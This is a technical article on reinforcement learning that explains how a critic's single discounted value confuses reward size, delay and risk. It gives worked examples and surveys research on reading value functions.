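# Telling reward size from reward delay in a critic's discounted value

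## Rewards, discounting and what a critic predicts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. Many agents contain a critic, a part that predicts from the current situation how much reward is still to come. The prediction is a single number that gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. A reward of 10 that arrives in five steps then counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.90, the same as a reward of 5.90 that arrives immediately. Someone who sees only the critic's output of 5.90 cannot tell which of the two rewards it is predicting.

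The same problem arises when the values differ slightly. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a drone that can fly up or down. If it flies up, it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points after four steps. If it flies down, it collects four coins worth 1 point each, after one, two, three and four steps. With a weight of 0.95 per step, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down has a value of 3.52. Both routes yield 4 points in total, but a reader can't tell from the two values that one route gives all its points at the end and the other gives them one at a time.

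### The terms and the formula

A state is the agent's situation at one step. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and it can be partly random. The size of a reward, which many papers call its magnitude, is its amount before discounting. Its delay is the number of steps until the agent receives it, with 0 for a reward on the current step. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of size r at delay t contributes γᵗr.

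The return is the sum of those contributions over one run. Runs from the same state can differ because the environment and the policy may both involve chance. The value of a state is the average return over all the runs that could follow, each weighted by its probability. A value is therefore defined for a particular policy and γ, and it generally changes if either does.

Write $R_t$ for the reward at delay t, which varies from run to run, and $m_t$ for its average. The list $m_0, m_1, m_2$ and so on is the expected-reward profile. Then

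$$V_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right] = m_0 + \gamma m_1 + \gamma^2 m_2 + \cdots = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t m_t$$

The middle step uses the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which holds even when the rewards depend on one another. Towers and colleagues prove the equality for values of this kind and point out that the profile determines the value, but different profiles can give the same value.

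The formula averages over chance in each $m_t$, then sums over time. Suppose an agent has an even chance of receiving 20 in five steps and otherwise gets nothing. Then $m_5$ is 10 and every other term is 0, so the value at γ = 0.9 is again 5.90. No run from that state has a return of 5.90, because half of them return 11.81 and the other half return 0. The same value can therefore come from a small reward now, a larger one later, or a gamble on one larger still. The next section covers how many other futures give the same value.

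Value in this sense is a property of an environment and a policy. The critic estimates it, usually with a neural network, and the estimate can be wrong. A value head is an output of such a network, trained to estimate the value at one particular γ. Critics usually have one value head, but *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes agents with several, each a small extra layer on top of a shared internal description of the state. Like the drone, these agents estimate Q-values. A Q-value is the value of taking a given action and then following the policy, and it is discounted in the same way.

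### How γ gets into the training target

Critics commonly learn by temporal-difference learning, which exploits a simple relation: the value of a state equals the average reward on this step plus γ times the average value of the state that comes next. After each step the algorithm compares the critic's old estimate for the state it has just left with a target built from that relation, and moves the estimate part of the way over:

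$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, r the reward on the step, and α the step size, a small number that sets how far the estimate moves.

Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1. The critic values state A at 5.00. The agent acts, receives no reward, and arrives in state B, which the critic values at 6.56, the correct value for a reward of 10 four steps away. The target for A is 0 + 0.9 × 6.56, or 5.90. The estimate for A is 0.90 below the target, so it rises by a tenth of that, to 5.09. With more visits it approaches 5.90.

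Suppose the critic also values a state C at 5.00. In C the agent receives 5.90 immediately and the episode ends, so the value of what comes next is 0. The target is 5.90 + 0.9 × 0, which is again 5.90, and the estimate for C also rises to 5.09. To the precision shown, the training signals in A and C are equal.

It helps to follow the reward of 10 backwards. The state in which the agent collects it settles at a value of 10. The state one step earlier settles at 9.00, and the ones before that at 8.10, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90. Each state hands a single product back to its predecessor. The algorithm keeps no record that the product began as a 10, or of how many times 0.9 has multiplied it since. (The hidden layers of a neural critic may well carry some trace of such things. But nothing in the target calls for the separate terms of the sum, and the output does not give them.)

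This is also why nobody can change γ in a critic after training it. The 0.9 appears explicitly in the target and implicitly in V(s′), which earlier updates built with the same 0.9. Some methods instead wait until the run ends and train on the whole return, so they don't rely on an estimate for the next state. They still add up the discounted rewards first, and the critic gets only the total.

### Impatience or risk

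In economics, the discount factor γ describes a preference for earlier rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the standard form of discounting to Koopmans, who derived it in 1960 from the assumptions that preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates and that people prefer an earlier reward to an otherwise equal later one. People who build reinforcement learning agents tend to use discounting for practical reasons, because it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end and makes repeated updates converge on a single answer. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares discounting across biology, economics and machine learning, and finds that reinforcement learning treats γ mostly as a setting that designers choose for computational convenience.

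The discount can also be read as risk instead of impatience. In this reading, rewards keep their full size however late they come, but the run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. With γ = 0.9, that is a one-in-ten chance. The run reaches delay 5 with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so a reward of 10 at that delay is worth 5.90 on average. In general, the run reaches delay t with probability γᵗ, and the agent then receives $m_t$ on average. This gives the term $\gamma^t m_t$ and the same sum as before. Fedus and colleagues state that this equality holds for all policies, states and actions.

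One can see it in a single step as well. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the value in a form that, for a fixed policy and a known next state, comes to

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\left(r + V(s')\right) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

The run stops with probability 1 − γ, and the agent receives only r. With probability γ, the agent receives r and continues to the next state. The expected return is therefore r plus γ times the value of the next state, which is the temporal-difference target.

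Treating γ as a preference or as a risk gives the same average return but different returns in individual runs. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a reward of 10 is five steps away. If γ represents a preference for earlier rewards and the reward is certain to arrive, every run has a discounted return of 5.90. If γ represents the risk that the reward never arrives, about 59 runs in 100 receive 10 and the rest receive nothing. A critic trained to predict the average return has the same output in both cases.

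*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that γ is the same in every state and for every action, so reading it as risk may misdescribe tasks in which the chance of ending depends on where the agent is or what it does. In those tasks, the varying risk affects the critic's value through the averages $m_t$, which fall because some runs end before the reward arrives. A single γ also assumes that the size of the risk is known. Fedus and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sozou, show that averaging over a range of possible risks produces discount curves of other shapes, including the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant.

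### How far ahead a value reaches

A common rule of thumb puts a critic's horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps. Under the risk interpretation of discounting, this is the average number of steps the agent gets, counting the current one. It is also the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a steady reward of 1 per step has this discounted value. The table gives the horizon for three common values of γ.

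| γ | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Weight of a reward at that delay | Contribution of a reward of 10 at delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 3.66 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.37 | 9.05 |

The rule is rough, as the third column shows. A reward at the horizon keeps more than a third of its weight, and a big enough reward can still add noticeably to the value from well beyond it. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 at delay 20, twice the horizon, adds 12.16 to the value, more than a reward of 10 on the current step. The horizon does indicate the scale on which delay matters. A five-step wait reduces a reward's weight by half a per cent at γ = 0.999 and by 41 per cent at γ = 0.9.

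With γ = 1 there is no discounting. If an episode is sure to end after a limited number of steps, the sum has finitely many terms, and the value is the average total reward still to come. A reward of 10 counts as 10 whether it is five steps away or five hundred, so the value carries no information about delay (see the section on when a single value is enough). If the task never ends, the sum may grow without limit, and then there is no value to predict.

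### Reading a critic for what the agent expects

A log of rewards records what happened. The critic's output, taken beforehand, gives what training has led the agent to predict, and "expects" here means only that prediction. The prediction can differ from the actual return even when the critic is perfect, as in the gamble above, where the value is 5.90 but no outcome gives a return of 5.90. It can also differ because the critic has learned something false, which is one good reason to examine the critic's output.

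In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) study a critic to learn how an agent perceives its environment, which they argue is essential to guaranteeing that it behaves safely. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it gains or loses 0.1 points as its health rises or falls. Mining a diamond is among the last and hardest achievements, and the agent needs an iron pickaxe to do it. The researchers freeze the critic, edit one feature of a state, and observe how the predicted value changes. In 95.61 per cent of the test states, the critic gave a higher value to the version with both diamond and pickaxe than to any version that lacked one or both. This is decent evidence that the critic responds to whether the agent can get the diamond,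 and not merely to whether one is in view.

The readings also helped to explain some odd behaviour. In 69.0 per cent of 10,000 evaluation episodes the agent walked into lava, which ends the episode without a penalty. Immediately before it did so, the predicted value was negative in 71.84 per cent of cases. Naderi and colleagues point to discounting as part of the reason. An agent with full health and nothing left to achieve can only lose health and win it back, and the loss comes first. At γ = 0.99, losing 0.1 now and regaining it twenty steps later sums to zero in points but to about −0.018 in value. Ending the episode is worth 0, which is better. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 points for dying, the behaviour stopped. (In the other 28 per cent of cases the critic did not predict a loss, so this cannot be the whole story.)

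Their most striking plot is harder to interpret. In the episode they show, the predicted value starts high and sinks to nearly zero. By step 300 the agent has collected almost everything except the diamond, which it finds at step 610. Naderi and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the critic has learned that the world holds a finite amount of reward, and that it uses the agent's inventory to judge how much is left. They have some support for this: giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the predicted value in both early and late scenes for 89.1 per cent of the episode pairs they tested. But at γ = 0.99, the figure they use in their own calculation about health, a diamond certain to arrive 310 steps later adds only 0.04 to the value at step 300. An accurate critic would therefore predict a value close to zero at that step whether there was nothing left to collect or a full point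 was 310 steps away.

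## Different futures that produce the same discounted value

Interpreting a critic's output starts with listing the futures that would produce it, such as the two that fit the Crafter critic's near-zero prediction. The list is easiest to write for a single reward that is certain to arrive. It gets much longer when rewards are uncertain or repeated, or when there are penalties.

### The equal-value curve

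A single reward of size r at delay t has the value V = γᵗr. Dividing both sides by γᵗ gives the size that a reward needs at each delay to produce a given value:

$$r = V\gamma^{-t}$$

Every point on this curve is a reward with the same discounted value. With γ = 0.9 and the value of 5.90 from the earlier examples (5.9049 before rounding), the curve passes through rewards of 5.90 at delay 0, 6.56 at delay 1, 10 at delay 5, 48.57 at delay 20 and about 222,000 at delay 100. Each extra step of delay multiplies the size by 1/0.9, an increase of about 11 per cent, so the size doubles roughly every 6.6 steps.

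Tannira and Bettencourt reach the same relation by asking how long to wait for a growing reward. Their rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and to collect it when the two rates become equal. In reinforcement learning, the discount rate is −ln γ, which is 0.105 per step at γ = 0.9. A reward that grows at this rate has the same discounted value whenever the agent collects it, so plotting its size against the delay gives the equal-value curve.

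Rewards that grow in other ways can have the same discounted value at more than one delay. For a reward that grows in a straight line, Tannira and Bettencourt show that the value rises with delay, peaks when the delay is one over the discount rate, and then falls. At γ = 0.9 the peak is at about 9.5 steps. If the reward starts at 0 and gains 1 on every step, the agent can collect 9 at delay 9 or 10 at delay 10, and both have a value of 3.49. Other pairs of delays, further apart on either side of the peak, have nearly equal values. A reader who knows exactly how the reward grows may therefore still be unable to tell from the value whether the agent will collect it early or late.

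Watching the critic for a few more steps may not show which future is coming. For example, a reward of 10 at delay 5 and a reward of 16.94 at delay 10 both start with a value of about 5.90. Both values rise by the same factor with each step, reaching 10.00 after five. An observer can tell the two futures apart only when the smaller reward is due, because the agent then either collects the 10 or collects nothing and the prediction rises to 11.11.

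### Five futures worth 5.90

The table lists five example futures that an accurate critic with γ = 0.9 would value at 5.90. Reward sizes are rounded to two decimal places.

| Future | How it comes to 5.90 | Average total reward, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.90 now | 5.90 × 1 | 5.90 |
| 10 at delay 5 | 10 × 0.9⁵ | 10 |
| 16.94 at delay 10 | 16.94 × 0.9¹⁰ | 16.94 |
| A 50 per cent chance of 33.87 at delay 10, otherwise nothing | 0.5 × 33.87 × 0.9¹⁰ | 16.94 |
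| 0.59 on every step, for ever | 0.59 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.59 × 10 | No limit |

A user would want to know different things about each of these futures. If 5.90 is due now, the user would ask what comes afterwards, and the answer is nothing. If 10 is due in five steps, there is time to interrupt the agent, and the user would want to know what it is heading for. The reward of 16.94 is nearly three times as large as the immediate one, but there is twice as long for something to go wrong as with the reward of 10. With the gamble, the user would want to know that half of all runs end with nothing. With the steady income of 0.59, there is no event to wait for, and stopping the agent loses only the income from later steps.

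None of these facts can be recovered from the discounted value. Averaging over runs gives the gamble the same value as the certain 16.94, even before discounting. The two also match at every other γ, a problem that comes up again later. Adding up the steps can give a lasting income the same value as a single payment.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) treats size, delay and likelihood as separate dimensions of a choice, and includes a small example that shows why a user might care about likelihood. An agent on a grid commits to one of six targets. One target gives an even chance of 70 or nothing at delay 3, and another gives a guaranteed 20 at delay 7. With γ = 0.8, the gamble is worth 17.92 and the guaranteed reward 4.19, so an agent that maximises average return prefers the gamble.

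Moghimi and colleagues then score the same targets with entropic risk, which lowers a future's score when its returns vary from run to run. At the milder of their two risk-averse settings, the gamble drops to 1.39 while the guaranteed 20 stays at 4.19, so the guaranteed reward now ranks higher. The average value alone doesn't show that a cautious person might object to the agent's choice.

The risk-averse score doesn't solve the wider problem, though. Another target gives an even chance of 40 or nothing at delay 1. Its average value is 16.00, and its risk-averse score is also 1.39, because the chance of getting nothing almost entirely determines the score at this setting. The score can distinguish a gamble from a sure reward, but not a chance of 40 soon from a chance of 70 later.

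All of this assumes an accurate critic. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, point out that while a critic is still learning from a starting estimate of zero, a high value can come from either a short delay or more updates. Suppose a reward of 10 is due on the current step, the episode then ends, and the critic moves a tenth of the way to its target at each visit. Its estimate is 5.70 after eight visits and 6.13 after nine. A value near 5.90 may therefore come from a critic that is still learning about an immediate reward of 10.

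### Costs and gains that cancel

Values near zero are especially ambiguous when rewards can be negative. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 now and a reward of 1.524 at delay 4. At γ = 0.9, the later reward contributes 1.524 × 0.6561, or 1.00, so the value is 0. An agent that expects no rewards also has a value of 0, even though the first agent's rewards sum to 0.524 before discounting.

The value stays at 0 if both amounts grow a thousandfold, to a penalty of 1,000 now and a reward of about 1,524 later. It also stays at 0 if the agent instead receives a reward of 1 now and a penalty of 1.524 later. A reader therefore can't tell from the value how large the rewards and penalties are, or whether the penalty is still to come.

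A discounted value can also be positive when the future includes a rare, large loss. Suppose the agent receives 9.39 now and has a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 at delay 10. The average loss at that delay is 10, which contributes −3.49 after discounting, so the total is 5.90. This is the same value as the five futures in the table, although many users would consider this future the most important one to rule out.

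Designers often combine positive and negative rewards. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) study a simulated taxi that gains 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping the passenger off. It loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Traffic makes one move in ten fail, and a failed move still burns fuel. Ruggeri and colleagues predict the probability of each kind of event at each future step, and compare two states that differ by one unit of fuel.

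With 10 units of fuel, the taxi heads straight for the passenger. The pickup is most likely after 4 or 5 steps and the drop-off after 9 or 10, but the taxi may run out of fuel at step 10 if traffic holds it up three times. With 9 units, it refuels first, so the pickup becomes likely only from about step 18 and the drop-off from about step 23, but the taxi is less likely to be stranded. An ordinary critic represents each of these strategies, including its risks, with a single number.

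If the task is simplified to the drop-off and the empty tank, and γ is 0.9, a certain drop-off at delay 25 has a value of 1.44. A certain drop-off at delay 10 has a value of 6.97, but about a 13 per cent chance of losing 100 at that delay instead lowers the value to 1.44 as well. A low value in such a task can therefore mean either that the taxi is taking a long, safe detour or that it is taking a quick route and risks running out of fuel.

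### One equation for a whole profile

All these cases arise because there are more unknowns than equations. A critic's value gives one equation, because it fixes only the discounted sum of the expected-reward profile, and every entry in the profile is an unknown. If rewards can arrive only at delays 0 to 10, there are eleven unknowns. A reader could choose ten of them freely and still solve for the last one, provided nothing else restricts the sizes.

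It is useful to look at the difference between two profiles. Let $d_t$ be the change in the average reward at delay t. The value stays the same exactly when

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t d_t = 0$$

so any change whose discounted sum is zero is invisible in the critic's output. Start with a reward of 10 at delay 5 and γ = 0.9. Add 2 at delay 1, take 4 away at delay 5, and add 1.305 at delay 8. The three changes contribute 1.80, −2.36 and 0.56, which cancel. The agent now expects 2, then 6, then 1.305, in place of a single 10, and the value is still 5.90.

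The simplest change that leaves the discounted value the same removes a reward of 1 at some delay and adds 1/γ one step later, or 1.11 when γ = 0.9. Over any finite number of steps, every change that preserves the value is a combination of such exchanges. Applying the exchange five times to a whole reward of 5.90 now moves it along the equal-value curve to 10 at delay 5. Applying it to parts of the reward gives all the profiles that spread the reward over several steps.

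Different futures can have almost the same discounted value. Towers and colleagues retrained agents that play Atari video games to predict the reward at each of the next 40 steps separately. In a position from the submarine game Seaquest, they compared firing now with doing nothing for a step. Firing brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting did, so the difference between the two sets of predictions had one spike in each direction and then settled near zero. At γ = 0.99, the setting these agents used, delaying a reward by one step reduces its contribution to the discounted value by only 1 per cent. A neural critic's ordinary error could easily be larger than that.

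Towers and colleagues also had too few equations during training. Their network has a separate output for each future step, and the outputs add up to the Q-value. They first tried to train it on the total alone, correcting the sum as one would for an ordinary critic. The individual outputs did not converge to the right rewards. This is expected, since any set of outputs with the right sum satisfies that training signal equally well. The method worked once each output had its own target. Separate outputs are therefore not enough to recover the profile if the training signal contains only the total.

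### The impossibility argument of Yau, Russell and Hadfield

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that one cannot work out afterwards what future an agent expected, even by examining everything it has learned instead of a single output. They want to explain an action by the outcome the agent is trying to achieve, and they claim to prove that no general method can produce such explanations after the fact in traditional reinforcement learning. Researchers must instead gather the information while they train the agent.

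The proof of Theorem 1 in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* relies on a small example. The agent can take either of two actions from a starting state, and each leads to a separate branch. Both branches give rewards of 0 and then 2, with no discounting, so both first actions have a Q-value of 2. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value may therefore choose either one.

An agent that always goes left and one that always goes right have the same Q-values throughout, but they pass through different states. A method that uses only the Q-values must give the same answer for both agents, so it is wrong about at least one. Yau and colleagues extend the argument to state values. It holds there because the starting state has a value of 2 whichever way the agent goes.

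In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, one reviewer fairly objected that the proof gives only a single counterexample. This shows that recovery is not always possible, but the reviewer could not see how it shows that recovery is never possible. The paper's claim about general methods still holds, because one counterexample is enough to show that a method doesn't work in every case. But the example doesn't show whether recovery works when there is no tie.

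### Taking away the tie

Suppose the right-hand branch gives a reward of 1.9 instead of 2. The Q-values are now 2 for left and 1.9 for right, so the agent goes left. A reader who knows how the environment responds to each action can follow the agent from state to state.

There is a formula for doing this in general. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the agent, following its policy, moves from each state to each other state in one step, and let I be the identity matrix. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, as

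$$\Psi = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

Each row of Ψ lists the expected number of visits to every state from one starting state, with later visits discounted. For the agent that goes left, with γ = 0.9, the row for the starting state has 1 for the start, 0.9 for the state on the left and 0 for the state on the right. Multiplying each entry by the average reward in that state and adding the results gives the value, which here is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

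The calculation also runs backwards. If V is the list of values for all the states and r is the list of average rewards in them, then V = Ψr, and so

$$r = (I - \gamma P)V$$

The average reward in a state is its value minus γ times the average value of the state that follows. State A is five steps from a reward of 10, while in state C the agent receives 5.90 and the episode ends. Both have a value of 5.90 once the critic has learned them. State A leads to a state with a value of 6.56, and 5.90 − 0.9 × 6.56 is 0, so the agent receives no reward in A. State C leads to the end, which has a value of 0, so the reward in C is the full 5.90. Continuing along the path from A would eventually reveal the 10.

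A reader with exact values for every state, a known policy and a known environment can therefore recover the full expected-reward profile. In the example that Yau and colleagues use, the tie prevents this by leaving P undetermined, because the Q-values don't settle which branch the agent takes. (A learned critic is less obliging than the formula. Errors in the two values carry over into their difference, and a small reward can disappear among them.)

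Size and delay can be confused even without a tie. States A and C could belong to an environment where the agent has only one available action in each state, so only one policy is possible. The critic would still output 5.90 for both states. Any method that uses only this output must give the same answer for a reward of 10 in five steps and a reward of 5.90 now. The reasoning has the same form as the proof of Theorem 1, but it applies to a single value under a single fixed policy.

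Both branches in the two-branch example pay 0 and then 2, so the size and timing of the reward are the same whichever way the agent goes, and the example doesn't confuse one with the other. But the Q-values don't show which states the agent will visit. Yau and colleagues therefore propose learning a record of expected visits, which they call a belief map, alongside the Q-values.

The taxi study also counts against the stronger reading of the theorem. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a nearly optimal policy, then trained predictors of future events under that policy. They checked the predictors against exact probabilities in the states that the taxi met over 10,000 episodes. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for each of the six kinds of event. The largest single errors were much worse, between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose and as high as 0.78 for actions it did not choose,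 so a user shouldn't rely heavily on any one prediction. Still, the study shows that one can learn the expected outcomes of a fixed policy after training the agent, if the environment is still available.

Yau and colleagues reply that an agent may have learned something false. Running the policy forward, or training new predictors on it, shows what will happen, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect. The reviewer who objected to the proof wrote that without this mismatch, it was unclear what the method added beyond simulating the agent. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer called the mismatch a major underlying assumption that the paper should have stated at the outset, and asked for evidence that it occurs in the real world.

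Someone reading a critic's output cannot easily tell whether it predicts a large, delayed reward or a smaller, immediate one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and, after training, a designer removes the reward of 10 that lay five steps beyond state A. A simulation from A now yields no reward, while the critic still outputs 5.90. Comparing the two shows an error of 5.90, but not whether the critic had learned to predict 10 in five steps or 5.90 immediately.

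## When a single value is enough to tell size from delay

Someone reading a critic's value usually has other information too. They may know which rewards the environment can give, see how the value changes as the agent acts, or be able to run the policy and record the rewards it collects. The best argument against training extra value heads is that they are unnecessary if the reader can already use this information to tell a small reward from a late one. This argument holds in more cases than the examples so far suggest, but it depends on conditions that are easy to break.

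### Known reward sizes

Suppose the only reward is 1, which the agent receives on reaching a goal, and the episode then ends. If the agent always gets there after the same number of steps t, the value is γᵗ, and so

$$t = \frac{\ln V}{\ln \gamma}$$

At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.59 means that the goal is five steps away. Nothing else is needed.

*AC-Teach* (2019), which presents a way for robots to learn from several imperfect teachers, proves a related result. If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, one state has a higher value than another exactly when the policy reaches a goal from it in fewer steps. (The goal there goes on paying 1 on every step after the agent arrives. This multiplies all the values by 1/(1 − γ), which a reader can divide out.)

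Chance breaks the rule. Let p be the probability that the agent ever reaches the goal, and T the number of steps it takes when it does. For a goal that pays once, the decomposition in *AC-Teach* becomes

$$V = p \times \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T} \mid \text{goal reached}\right]$$

At γ = 0.9, with a reward of 1, certain arrival in five steps has a value of 0.59. A 90 per cent chance of arriving in four steps has the same value, as does a 59 per cent chance of being at the goal already. So even a reader who knows the exact size of the reward can't tell from the value alone whether the agent is slow or unreliable.

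Even when the agent is certain to reach the reward, the value doesn't give the average delay if the arrival time varies. An agent with an even chance of taking one step or twelve also has a value of 0.59 and takes 6.5 steps on average, but the formula for t gives five. The formula underestimates the average because an early arrival raises the value by more than an equally late one lowers it.

The value does still limit what can happen. *SUN* (2026), a paper on how agents can seek out novel states, derives a bound on the probability of reaching a goal within n steps. Runs that arrive in time contribute at most 1 each to the average, and all other runs contribute at most γⁿ⁺¹. Rearranging gives

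$$\Pr[T \le n] \ge \frac{V - \gamma^{n+1}}{1 - \gamma^{n+1}}$$

With V = 0.59 and γ = 0.9, the agent has at least a 13 per cent chance of arriving within five steps and at least a 43 per cent chance of arriving within eleven. These guarantees are weak, since the true figure could be 100 per cent in both cases, but they require only one value and hold whether or not the environment is random.

Some designers choose rewards so that the value measures the time left in the episode. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) do this in *π*0.6*, which trains robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The reward is −1 on every step until the episode ends, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure, with no discounting. If success is certain, the value is minus the average number of steps left. They divide this value by the length of the task's longest episode, which puts the critic's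 output between −1 and 0.

A risk of failure also makes the value an unreliable measure of the time remaining. If the penalty for failure is 1,000, a value of −300 before rescaling could mean certain success in 300 steps, or an episode with 200 steps left and a one-in-ten chance of failing at the end. This critic's network assigns probabilities to 201 ranges of return before averaging them, so a reader can look for a separate cluster of very low returns, which would point to a risk of failure.

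Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, set the penalties so that successful and failed runs can't have the same return. Each step of a run of length T adds a penalty of 1/T, and failure adds a further 1, so successful runs score from 0 up to 1 and failed runs from 1 up to 2. Lv and colleagues write that this resolves "the ambiguity between progress and failure", which is true for the return of a finished run. But an average over possible runs can still mix the two. A score of 0.7 could mean certain success with 70 per cent of the run left, or an even chance of failure with 20 per cent left. Because the penalty per step depends on T, the score gives the share of the run that remains, not the number of steps.

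*SEEQ* (Singh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a reward of 1 when it finishes its current subtask, such as grasping an object, and uses γ = 0.999. Since the reward is always 1, the critic's value can be converted into a delay if the robot is sure to finish. A value of 0.5 then means the subtask will end in 693 steps, which is about 12 seconds if each cycle of the robot's 60 Hz control loop counts as a step.

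In one of Singh and colleagues' plots, the value drops after the robot fails to close a flap on a food container, then recovers. Failed grasps in a grocery-packing task produce similar drops. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would mean a delay of 288 steps, about five seconds, if the robot were still certain to succeed. It could equally mean that the chance of success had fallen by a quarter, with no change in timing. Singh and colleagues need only the combined number because they use the critic to pick the best of eight candidate action sequences. Someone deciding whether to step in and help the robot would want to know whether success had become less likely or was just further away.

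### Values along a path

A reader who doesn't know the reward sizes can watch the value change. As in the comparison of states A and C, the average reward on the current step is the value minus γ times the average value of the next state:

$$m_0 = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The table shows what an observer would see at γ = 0.9 for four of the futures worth 5.90, if the critic is accurate.

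| Future at the start | Value at the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.90 now | 5.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 at delay 5 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 16.94 at delay 10 | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 10.00 | 11.11 |
| 0.59 on every step | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 |

One step is enough to identify the immediate reward. It also identifies the steady income, for which the difference is 5.90 − 0.9 × 5.90, or 0.59. But the rewards of 10 and 16.94 look the same until the smaller one is due, so the observer has to follow the path until the agent collects the reward to learn its size.

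The formula also needs the average value over every state that could come next, and a single run visits only one of them. Suppose the agent with an even chance of 33.87 at delay 10 learns on its first step whether it has won. The value then jumps to 13.12 or falls to 0. The average is 6.56, which discounts back to the original value of 5.90, so the correct difference is 0. An observer who sees only a losing run would calculate 5.90, as if the agent had just received a reward of that size. The observer can see from the reward log that no reward arrived, so the calculation must be wrong, but still doesn't know what the critic had been predicting.

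Risk also changes the rate of the climb. Suppose the run has a 5 per cent chance of ending on every step before the reward arrives. The value of a state is then 0.9 × 0.95 times the value of the next state if the run survives. On surviving runs, the value therefore grows by a factor of 1/(0.9 × 0.95), or 1.17, per step, compared with 1.11 without the risk. A value of 5.90 would climb to 6.91, 8.08 and 9.45, and reach 12.92 after five steps. If the reward is due then, its size is 12.92, rather than the 10 it would be without the risk.

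An observer can divide 1.11 by 1.17 to get 0.95, the chance of surviving a step, which no single value would reveal. But the calculation assumes that the agent receives no rewards or penalties along the way. A penalty of 0.31 on the first step, with no risk of the episode ending, would also make the value rise from 5.90 to 6.91. The observer needs the reward log to rule that out.

All of this requires an accurate critic, especially as γ approaches 1, because the value then climbs so slowly that a small error can hide the change. The path also takes five steps to show whether the agent was heading for a reward of 10 or 16.94, and by then it is too late to stop the agent from collecting the 10.

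### Running the policy

A reader with a simulator can run the policy many times from the state in question, without waiting for real rewards, and record the size and delay of each simulated one. These runs give the expected-reward profile and the spread of outcomes. If the critic is accurate, they are enough to tell reward size from delay, because its value is by definition the average return over such runs. This is the most serious objection to taking extra readings, and anyone with a good simulator and a critic they trust should probably use the simulator instead.

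The reply, as before, is that the critic may have learned to predict something else. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* lists several reasons why learned values and forward simulations come apart:

- The environment may involve chance. A few simulated runs can then be unrepresentative. Over 100 runs of the gamble on 33.87, the average reward would typically miss the true 16.94 by about 1.7.
- The environment may have changed since training. Yau and colleagues note that this is particularly common when several agents interact, because the other agents can change their behaviour.
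- The learning method may be biased. Q-learning, for instance, builds its target from the highest of the estimates for the next actions, so it tends to pick out estimates that are too high by accident.
- The agent may have learned from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, that doesn't match what it meets now. The paper singles out hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed runs as if the state they ended in had been the goal.

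Yau and colleagues use blackjack to show the effect of a poor buffer. They train one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored games, then record the outcomes each has learned to associate with taking another card. The second agent overestimates the chance of going bust and stops drawing too early. Simulating its policy would show that it stops early, but not that this overestimate is the reason.

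However, a mismatch doesn't always mean that the critic is wrong. In the same paper, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but receives the positions and speeds only as one of 162 coarse combinations. Rerunning the simulation from an exact starting point always gives the same motion. The agent's predictions are much more spread out, which Yau and colleagues attribute to the coarse combinations, since each one covers many starting points that soon lead to different places.

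The current policy can also behave differently from the data the critic was trained on. Amin and colleagues first train their critic on human demonstrations, and later on a mixture of demonstrations and attempts by earlier versions of the robot's policy, so it estimates the steps left under the behaviour in that data. If the current policy is faster, a simulation will finish sooner than the critic predicts, even if the critic has learned its data perfectly.

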